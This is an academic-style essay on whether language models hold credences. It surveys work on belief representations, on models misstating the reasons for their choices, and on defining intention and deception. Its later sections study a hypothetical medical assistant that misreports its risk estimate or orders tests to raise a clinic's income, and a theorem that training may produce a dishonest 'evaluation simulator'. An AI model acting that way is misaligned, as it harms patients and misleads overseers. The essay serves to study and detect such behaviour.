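Keeling and Street make three claims about credences in language models. One is that when researchers say, for example, that a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not just claims about tokens, so they generally don't mean just the probability of the next token. Many of them also want models to report their own confidence honestly, and worry that a model might only imitate a calibrated person. That worry makes little sense if "confidence" is only a useful number that researchers can get out of the model, whether or not the model has any confidence of its own.

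They also conclude that researchers mean credences in the mentalist sense, partly because those researchers cite what models report and how often models repeat an answer, rather than consistent choices, as evidence. This conclusion was reasonable in 2024 but doesn't fit all later work. Smolin and Wilder rely heavily on choices and say that they evaluate beliefs in purely predictive terms.

Keeling and Street also claim that language models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because models learn to imitate human language through processes unlike those behind human speech. A better argument would be that credences best explain what models can do. For instance, a model can move around a simulated environment with text commands and then describe its layout. It may have internal states that correspond to degrees of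 confidence about the layout, or it may have learned statistical patterns in language that are enough for the task.

Some evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate network that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not come from a belief. A probe could also use a model's desires, if it had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences than for false ones. Even a representation of truth might only distinguish true from false, without the degrees that a credence needs.

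Finally, they claim that current methods may not track credences even if models have them, because of the problems with sampling and token probabilities described earlier.

More recent results partly answer this concern. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions from a single stated probability nearly as well as from all the other outputs together. A credence would naturally explain the connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, but training could also have taught the model suitable answers to each kind of question separately. This second explanation becomes less convincing as the predictions extend to new kinds of decisions.

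### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network. They accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but think that the behaviour of language models provides too little evidence. A model can't receive the money it wins in a bet, and it's unclear whether it would care about the money if it could, so bets and scoring rules give it no reason to be honest. But researchers can read all of a model's activations, change them and run the model again, which they can't do with a person. Later experiments avoid part of the problem with bets by telling the model which payoffs to maximise, but their results then depend on the model following that instruction.

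Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because developers train it only to predict text. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a model predict text. They propose four standards for judging whether a representation in the model is like a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

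*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein require truth rather than just reasonable belief because truth is easier to check and better explains a model's success. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because other properties correlate with truth in any set of test questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect a model's beliefs. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40 to 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

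*Coherence* requires the representation to obey logic or the laws of probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. A method that reads the model's belief in two sentences must also be able to read its belief in combinations of them, such as their conjunction. Many representations other than beliefs meet these requirements, including a representation of what is true in some imaginary world.

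*Uniformity* requires researchers to be able to read the representation the same way across subjects, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. This standard is partly practical, since without it nobody could use the method on questions whose answers are unknown. There is some evidence that models fail it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the activation pattern that separated true from false sentences could differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

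*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper to somebody going out in the rain. If researchers make its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" more like that of a false sentence, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because a truthful model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but use them very differently.

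Tests of behaviour bear on each standard without settling it:

| Standard | Closest test of behaviour | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier scores on questions with known answers | Whether anything inside the model is as accurate as its answers |
| Coherence | Consistency checks and Dutch books | Whether incoherence comes from the representation or from the way the model reports it |
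| Uniformity | Predicting decisions in one subject area from behaviour in others | Whether the model represents truth the same way in each area |
| Use | Comparing bets and decisions with stated probabilities | Whether a common internal state causes both |

Betting tests therefore mainly address use, while consistency checks mainly address coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also fit together over time, so a model could meet all of their four standards and still revise its probabilities badly after seeing evidence.

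### A model that follows a stated rule

Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models come close to estimating a probability and then applying the decision rule in the prompt. Suppose a model writes that a patient has a 0.12 probability of kidney disease and that the threshold for screening is 0.10, then recommends screening. A behaviourist who varied the threshold and saw the recommendation change at 0.12 would say that the model's credence was 0.12.

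A spreadsheet with a risk formula and a threshold could also make coherent choices. An interpretationist might accept that the spreadsheet has one very limited belief, or might call that attribution pointless because the formula already predicts everything the spreadsheet does. A language model is a better candidate, since attributing a single credence to it can help predict its answers to bets, ratings and yes-or-no questions that nobody programmed individually.

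Following the rule is weak evidence of belief, though. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a probability but no data, it applied the threshold correctly every time with reasoning on. It had no evidence of its own for that probability, and would presumably have applied the threshold to a different one in the same way. Decisions that match a probability the model gave in a separate conversation are more informative, because the model has to arrive at similar numbers twice.

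A mentalist would want to know whether the number causes the decision. Researchers could change 0.12 to 0.08 in the model's written reasoning and see whether the model stops recommending the screening. If it does, the written number has at least part of the causal role of a credence in that conversation. The number would be a stronger candidate for a credence if it also affected behaviour that the rule didn't cover, such as which follow-up questions the model asked the patient.

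### A model playing a character

Suppose a user tells a model to play a Victorian doctor who is convinced that bad air causes cholera. The model may give the claim a probability of 0.95, and give advice and place bets that fit that probability, without contradicting itself. Without the instruction, the same model gives the claim a probability near zero.

A behaviourist can avoid a contradiction by attributing the 0.95 credence only to the model under that instruction. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model from its instances. They mention that a model in a particular persona could also hold beliefs, but they did not test personas.

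An interpretationist can explain the doctor's answers in two ways. Either the character believes that bad air causes cholera, or the model believes that bacteria do and wants to play its part well. The two explanations make the same predictions as long as the play continues, because a different desire makes up for the different belief, as it did with the farmer and her harvest. Their predictions differ if the user interrupts to say that his child really has cholera. A model that is only acting should drop the role and tell him to get medical help, while a doctor who believed in bad air might tell him to open the windows. If nothing made the model leave the role, the simpler interpretation would be that the belief was real.

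Evidence from inside the model might help, but coherence wouldn't, because "true according to the doctor" is a coherent property. Researchers would have to test whether the model still represents the bacterial explanation as true and uses it, for instance to predict a Victorian's mistakes.

The same problem can arise outside fiction, because developers also train everyday assistants to have a certain character. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to sound cautious, and it gives a 0.30 probability of illness where the underlying model would give 0.10 under other instructions. If the assistant consistently acts on 0.30, we should use that number to predict its advice. The 0.10 may be better for predicting what the model will do if someone persuades it to abandon the persona.

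### A model that misreports its reasons

A model's explanation of a choice may not match what drove the choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with problems that offered two options, each better than the other on at least one attribute. In one set, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other sets covered public policies and software.

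They used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute, with the formula

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *P*(*A*) is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how many levels better A is on attribute *f*, and $\beta_f$ is the weight on that attribute. The constant $\beta_0$ allows for a general tendency to pick the option labelled A. Suppose $\beta_0$ is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.6 for durability. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety, the sum is 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.2, or 1.5, and the model should choose A about 82% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the inferred reason.

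Freedman and Toni then compared these predictions with what the models did on 100 new problems. They tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the overall result and three of the individual results.

| | Choice matched the prediction | Stated reason matched the inferred one |
|---|---|---|
| All models and subjects | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning, policy | 89.0% | 85.2% |
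| GPT-5-nano without reasoning, software | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B with reasoning, drugs | 65.2% | 42.0% |

The choices were clearly not random. Simpler rules, such as picking the option that is better on more attributes, predicted them less well. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named that attribute as their reason at most 0.3% of the time. Asking the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was did no better than asking for its reason directly, with a match of 61.3%.

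The highest match rate the models could achieve was about 80%, because Freedman and Toni inferred the reason for the choice they predicted, even when the model chose the other option. A sensible reason for the actual choice could hardly match in those cases. The models' 61% is about three quarters of that maximum. But guessing would also do well, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option and sometimes only one does. If the levels were evenly distributed, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would match the inferred reason roughly 60 to 70% of the time when its choice matched the prediction. On average, the stated reasons may therefore be only slightly better than such guesses, and GPT-5-nano's reasons on software were worse.

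In some mismatches, the top two attributes also contribute similar amounts. In the example, efficacy contributes 1.5 and durability 1.2, so a model that named durability would not be far wrong. Freedman and Toni inferred reasons for the choices the models had actually made. The stated reason differed from the inferred one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11% of the time where they were furthest apart.

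Their most direct evidence comes from 314 cases in which the stated and inferred reasons differed. Deleting the inferred attribute from the problem changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute it had named. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since across all the models about 27% of pairs of answers to the same problem differed when the researchers changed only the order or labels or asked again. The named attribute may therefore have had little influence in many of these cases.

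Freedman and Toni call this a weak form of "superficial belief", based on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns of outward behaviour. They acknowledge that it falls short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. It is also unclear how much the weights reflect belief rather than preference. A heavy weight on safety could reflect a belief that safety does most for patients over five years, or a preference for safety for other reasons, in which case the model is only partly following the stated goal.

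None of the three accounts requires a believer to know its own reasons. A behaviourist can infer the weights from the choices and treat the explanation as separate behaviour. A mentalist can say that an inner state caused the choice and that the model couldn't report it, as happens with people. An interpretationist must also account for the explanation, most simply by supposing that the model has beliefs about the drugs and a mistaken belief about why it chose one. The experiment gives a reason to distrust a model's account of its decisions but did not test whether the model's stated probabilities were its credences.

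### What evidence would change the argument?

Mentalists would have much better evidence for credences if researchers found an internal quantity that varied by degrees and that they could change directly. Raising it should raise the model's stated probability, make the model accept bets at worse odds, and affect actions that the prompt didn't link to a probability. The case would be weaker if different mechanisms produced the statements and the decisions. Sun and colleagues' training experiment is weak evidence that they do, since training a model only on probabilities barely improved its decisions, and vice versa. However, the training may have changed how the model used an underlying credence without changing the credence itself.

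For interpretationists, the most useful evidence would come from longer tasks. Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, and they name other kinds of task as an important next step. If beliefs inferred early in a task predicted what a model did much later, after it had received new evidence, its behaviour would be harder to explain without beliefs. A rival account that predicted behaviour in new situations equally well without mentioning beliefs would be evidence against attributing them. Behaviourists would have to stop attributing credences to a model if rewording the same bet kept changing which credences fitted its choices, or if no credences fitted them at all.

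No experiment would settle all of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results but deny that they are evidence of belief. If researchers searched thoroughly and found no internal representation that met the four standards, Herrmann and Levinstein would no longer find it very useful to attribute beliefs to the model, but an interpretationist could still do so as long as the predictions held. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Strong evidence of both kinds would satisfy most people on either side.

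A probability that fits a medical assistant's past decisions may be enough to predict its ordinary advice. But researchers who want to find out whether the assistant is hiding what it knows need evidence that can distinguish the credences it has from those it only acts as if it has.

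## What does incoherence imply about whether an AI serves its user by its own beliefs?

An AI serves its user by its own beliefs when it chooses the action that best promotes the user's goals given its credences. To check whether an action meets this standard, an observer has to assume what those credences are. If the AI's reports and choices imply different credences, the answer can depend on which ones the observer uses.

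A hypothetical patient would lose 10 points from an unnecessary test, 20 points from a missed illness, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability of illness, testing has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) and not testing has an expected loss of 20*p*. These are equal when *p* = 1/3, so testing is worthwhile when the risk is higher than that. A medical assistant states that the risk is 20% but orders the test.

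If the assistant's credence is 0.20, testing has an expected loss of 8 and not testing has an expected loss of 4, so the assistant failed the patient by its own beliefs. If its credence is 0.40, the expected loss is 6 for testing and 8 for not testing, so it chose correctly. The patient's eventual diagnosis would not show whether the assistant chose correctly by its own beliefs, because a test can be worth ordering and still find nothing.

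An observer can judge a few actions without knowing the assistant's credence. Suppose the assistant knows that a second test finds the same illnesses as the first but leaves every patient 5 points worse off. The second test is never the best choice for the patient, so confusion about the risk can't excuse ordering it.

### Four explanations for one decision

The assistant may have misreported its credence, pursued a goal the patient doesn't share, or misapplied the decision rule, or it may have no stable credence. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an observer changes the questions. This proposal combines methods that researchers have used separately, and the combination is untested.

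| Explanation | Both of the patient's losses double | The prompt says to test only above 33% | Risk implied by related questions | The original questions again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of 0.40, misreported | Still orders the test | Orders the test | About 0.40 | Same mismatch |
| Credence of 0.20, and the clinic's income from the test is worth 5 points to the assistant | Stops | Could go either way | About 0.20 | Same mismatch |
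| Credence of 0.20, and a mistake in working out the threshold | Still orders the test | Stops | About 0.20 | Same mismatch |
| No stable credence | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Varies | Mismatch comes and goes |

Doubling both losses leaves the threshold at one third, so an assistant with a credence of 0.40 should keep ordering the test. For the assistant that values the clinic's income, testing originally scores −8 + 5, or −3, and not testing scores −4. With doubled losses the scores are −11 and −8, so it should stop ordering the test. It should also stop if the observer tells it that the clinic will receive the money whether or not the test is done.

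Changing the payoffs doesn't expose every conflicting goal. An assistant with a credence of 0.20 that counted a missed illness as 2.67 times as bad as the patient does would make the same choices as one with a credence of 0.40, however the observer changed the losses. This is the same problem as with the farmer. The observer might tell the two assistants apart by having each choose, on the patient's behalf, between a prize if the patient is ill and a known 30% chance of the same prize. An assistant with a credence of 0.40 should choose the first option, and one with a credence of 0.20 should choose the second, provided it thinks the prize is worth the same to the patient whether the patient is ill or well.

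Related questions can reveal a misreported credence if the assistant distorts only its direct answer. Suppose it directly reports a 0.20 probability that the patient is ill. It also gives a 0.5 probability that the patient has a fever, and puts the probability of illness at 0.6 with a fever and 0.2 without one. These answers imply a 0.40 probability of illness, which contradicts the direct answer. But an assistant that halved every probability of illness would answer 0.3 and 0.1 instead, which imply 0.20, so the check would not reveal the distortion.

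Knowing the patients' true diagnoses would help here, because we could then apply the check that Yamin and colleagues use for information missing from a stated probability. Suppose that, among patients to whom the assistant gives a 20% risk, those it tests are ill more often than those it doesn't. A wish to earn money for the clinic would not explain that difference.

An observer can check for a misapplied rule with the matched prompts from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which present the same decision as a threshold, a pair of losses or a bet. If the assistant orders the test only when the prompt describes losses, it has probably converted the losses into the wrong threshold. But an assistant that favoured the clinic might behave the same way, because breaking an explicit 33% rule would be easy to notice.

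Repeating the questions shows whether the mismatch was a fluke. Suppose the assistant has a steady credence of 0.35, but its stated probabilities vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. It would then state 0.20 or less about 7% of the time, and ordering the test would still be right by its own beliefs. If the assistant has no stable credence, repetition alone won't settle the matter, because its average stated probability will change when the observer rewords or reorders the questions.

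### What to conclude when the reports conflict

Suppose the observer has repeated and reworded the question and still gets answers ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. Ordering the test is the right choice across that whole range, since it beats not testing by 2 points at 0.4 and by 8 at 0.6. Any incoherence in the assistant's credences therefore makes no difference to this decision.

If the answers range from 0.2 to 0.5, they don't determine whether the assistant did what was best by its own beliefs. Ordering the test is 4 points worse than not ordering it at 0.2 and 5 points better at 0.5. An observer advising the patient could reasonably prefer the test as the prudent choice, since its worst expected loss in the range is 8, compared with 10 for not testing. But that doesn't show that the test was the best choice by the assistant's own beliefs.

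Philosophers sometimes represent an unsettled belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. One common rule then permits any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. As a standard for serving the user, this rule would reward incoherence, because an assistant whose answers ranged from 0 to 1 could either order the test or refuse it and meet the standard. Requiring the action to be best under every probability in the set is too strict. If the answers ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, neither option would meet the standard, yet the assistant has to take one of them. It seems better to say that the assistant served the patient if its action is best throughout the range, that it failed the patient if its action is best nowhere in the range, and to leave the question open otherwise.

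A range of answers is not a set of credences, because the range widens as more answers are collected even if the credence stays the same. If an assistant has a steady credence of 0.35 and its answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10, five answers will typically span about 0.23 and a hundred will span about 0.50. An observer who treats every answer as a possible credence will therefore find more decisions undetermined the more often they ask.

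Averaging is defensible when the answers are noisy measurements of one credence and the errors cancel. Smolin and Wilder assume something like this, since in their statistical model the stated probability equals the latent belief on average. Even then, the average may be too imprecise to decide a close case. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean of 25 answers has a standard error of 0.02, so a mean of 0.35 is compatible with a credence anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.39. It would take about 140 answers to put the whole interval above one third.

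The verdict can also depend on how the answers are averaged, in which case it deserves little weight. For example, answers of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.50 have an ordinary mean of 0.337, just above the threshold, but averaging their log odds gives 0.325, just below it.

An average is also misleading if different lines of reasoning lead to different credences, as they seemed to in Smolin and Wilder's experiment with replayed passages. Suppose the assistant reasons its way to 0.2 in one conversation and, by a different line of reasoning, to 0.5 in another, where it then orders the test. The average, 0.35, isn't its credence in either conversation. The relevant credence is the one it had when it ordered the test, which an observer could estimate by replaying that reasoning and asking for a probability several times.

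### Intentions that depend on beliefs

Incoherence doesn't show bad intent, because confusion produces it too. If well-meaning assistants contradict themselves as often as ill-meaning ones, a contradiction is no evidence of which kind an assistant is. A coherent assistant can also have bad intent. One that aims to raise the clinic's income can have a credence of 0.20, report it accurately, answer every related question consistently and still order a test that is bad for the patient. An assistant that lies can keep its false reports consistent too, for example by answering as though one false claim were certain.

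A direct test of intention would not rely on coherence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Someone who burns down his garage for the insurance money would not bother if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. If the fire also destroys a neighbour's car, he does not intend that, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

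Under this definition, an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. An assistant that believes a scanner is broken can't be ordering a scan on it to find an illness. An observer who doesn't know what the assistant believes often can't tell what it intends.

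The paper also defines intention by behaviour alone. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. When a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and his co-authors take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical help.

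Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The authors suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, so the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a medical assistant that the clinic will receive its money anyway could also change its beliefs or priorities in unintended ways.

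Ward and his co-authors prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions agree only under strong conditions. The agent must choose optimally after every possible change to its environment, and switch to a different policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close to meeting these conditions. A model does not come close if it misapplies thresholds or if its credence changes with the wording of a question. The behavioural test is therefore least reliable for the models whose incoherence made an observer suspicious.

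### Deception without a settled belief

Deception also depends on belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use an earlier definition by Ward and others, under which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

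Their main example is a game in which a signaller, who is strong 90% of the time, either defends or retreats. An opponent sees which it does and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength (retreating if weak, defending if strong). If the opponent attacks only when the signaller retreats, a weak signaller gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends and the opponent wrongly believes it is strong.

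The weak signaller has observed that it is weak, but by the definition of belief it has no belief about its strength, because it would defend either way. It still counts as a deceiver, since the definition of deception requires only that it not believe the false claim. An assistant with no stable credence could also meet that condition, because it has no belief.

The definition also makes belief depend on the stakes. An assistant with a credence of 0.40 that our patient is ill orders the test, as it would if it had observed the illness, but would not order it if it had observed that he was healthy. By the definition, it therefore believes he is ill, although it thinks he is more likely to be healthy. It might tell a nervous patient "you are probably not ill" so that he will agree to the test. If he believes he is well but is in fact ill, the definition can count this as deception, although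 most people would call the statement honest.

The traditional definition of lying, as given in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), is stricter about belief. To lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A sincere mistake is therefore not a lie, but a true statement can be a lie if the speaker thinks it is false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is not, and the comrade turns out to be there.

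On this definition, an assistant that states 20% is lying only if it believes the risk is something else. If it has no credence about the illness, it isn't lying, though it may mislead the patient by suggesting that it has a credence. In a similar case from the entry, a beggar with no children says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks the statement is neither true nor false, he isn't lying, even if he is trying to deceive.

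### Incoherence that follows the AI's interests

Contradictions might be better evidence of bad intent if they appeared only where the AI's interests differ from the user's, since there is no obvious reason why confusion would lead an AI to favour the clinic. The argument below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an observer gives two assistants the same 300 cases. A test earns the clinic money in 100 of them, has no effect on its income in another 100, and loses it money in the rest. Each cell of the table gives the number of tests an assistant ordered after stating a risk below 33%, followed by the number it refused after stating a risk above 33%.

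| Effect of a test on the clinic | Assistant that favours the clinic | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Earns money | 27 and 3 | 27 and 3 |
| No effect | 6 and 6 | 27 and 3 |
| Loses money | 3 and 27 | 27 and 3 |

An observer who looked only at cases where the clinic earns money could not tell the two assistants apart. The cautious assistant orders too many tests everywhere, perhaps because its training punished missed illnesses. Reversing the clinic's interest is therefore a much better check than comparing the number of contradictions in sensitive and ordinary cases. It also accounts for the possibility that cases involving money are harder, since harder cases should produce more errors in both directions.

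The reversal doesn't rule out every innocent explanation. If insurers pay only for patients they consider high-risk, a payment is evidence of illness and a loss is evidence of health. An assistant that learned about the payment only when it made the decision would then contradict its earlier report for a good reason. The observer can prevent this by setting the payment with a coin toss, telling the assistant so, and giving it the same information when asking for the probability. The assistant might also have understood that it was supposed to protect the clinic's finances. It would then be serving a goal the patient doesn't share, but it might say so if asked.

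Searching many topics for selective contradictions can turn up false patterns. An observer who tests 50 topics, and accepts any result that would arise by chance 5% of the time, should expect two or three false alarms. The results would be much more convincing if the observer had predicted before the test which topics would show contradictions, and in which direction.

A careful deceiver would not contradict itself. It could raise its stated risk from 20% to 40% whenever the clinic stood to gain, then order the test to match. The coin toss can expose this too, because the patient's risk can't depend on the toss. If stated risks are higher on average when the clinic wins the toss, something other than the evidence is affecting them. The comparison would still miss an assistant that exaggerated the risk for every patient.

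Even a clear result would show only that the clinic's income affects what the assistant says or does. To call this deception, an observer would also need evidence of what the assistant believed. It is often unclear which interests to test in a language model, since nobody has established that a model wants anything, including money for a clinic.

### Can training guarantee honest reports?

If developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly, an observer would not have to infer them from contradictions. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee honest reporting, even if the feedback is always correct, but they prove a narrower claim.

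Under one definition, which represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Honesty is different from truthfulness. A football referee who rules a good goal offside because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes is honest but not truthful.

The central proof compares an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which answers whatever the evaluator would believe. Suppose that developers train a medical assistant only on patients whom doctors diagnose correctly. Training can't distinguish an honest assistant from a simulator, because the most probable diagnosis and the doctors' conclusion earn the same reward on every case. But if the assistant later sees patients with a rare illness that doctors miss, an honest assistant would report the illness, while a simulator would say that the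 patient is healthy.

The theorem assumes that the training method favours none of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, and that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside training. It shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, not how likely this is. If the method favoured honest agents, for instance because honesty was easier to learn, the theorem would not apply. A companion theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Under some further assumptions, every agent that maximises the reward will then give dishonest answers.

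Rewarding consistency might not remove the indifference. The evaluator in the theorem has a correct model of the world and makes the best guess it can from limited information. Its probabilities are therefore coherent, and an agent that simulated them would pass a consistency check. Real doctors, however, contradict themselves, so a check might catch an agent that copied their contradictions.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent, which suggests that rewarding true answers could teach honesty. But the proof requires the agent's observations to determine the answer with certainty, which they don't if, for example, they show only that a patient has a 20% risk of illness.

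Their definition of honesty doesn't resolve the assistant's mismatch either. The honest answer to "Is the patient ill?" is no whether the assistant's credence is 0.20 or 0.40, but only a credence of 0.40 justifies the test. Friedl and colleagues study assertions because language models mostly make assertions in conversation, and they say the definition would need to change for questions about credences. They also assume the agent always has well-defined credences, so the theorem does not cover an assistant without a stable credence.

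Honest assertions can even contradict each other. Suppose an assistant gives each of three illnesses a probability of 0.3, is sure that the patient has at most one of them, and gives the remaining 0.1 to the patient being healthy. If asked about each illness separately, it should answer no every time, because each is probably absent. If asked whether the patient has any of the three, it should answer yes. The four answers can't all be true, even though the assistant's credences are coherent and each answer is its best guess.
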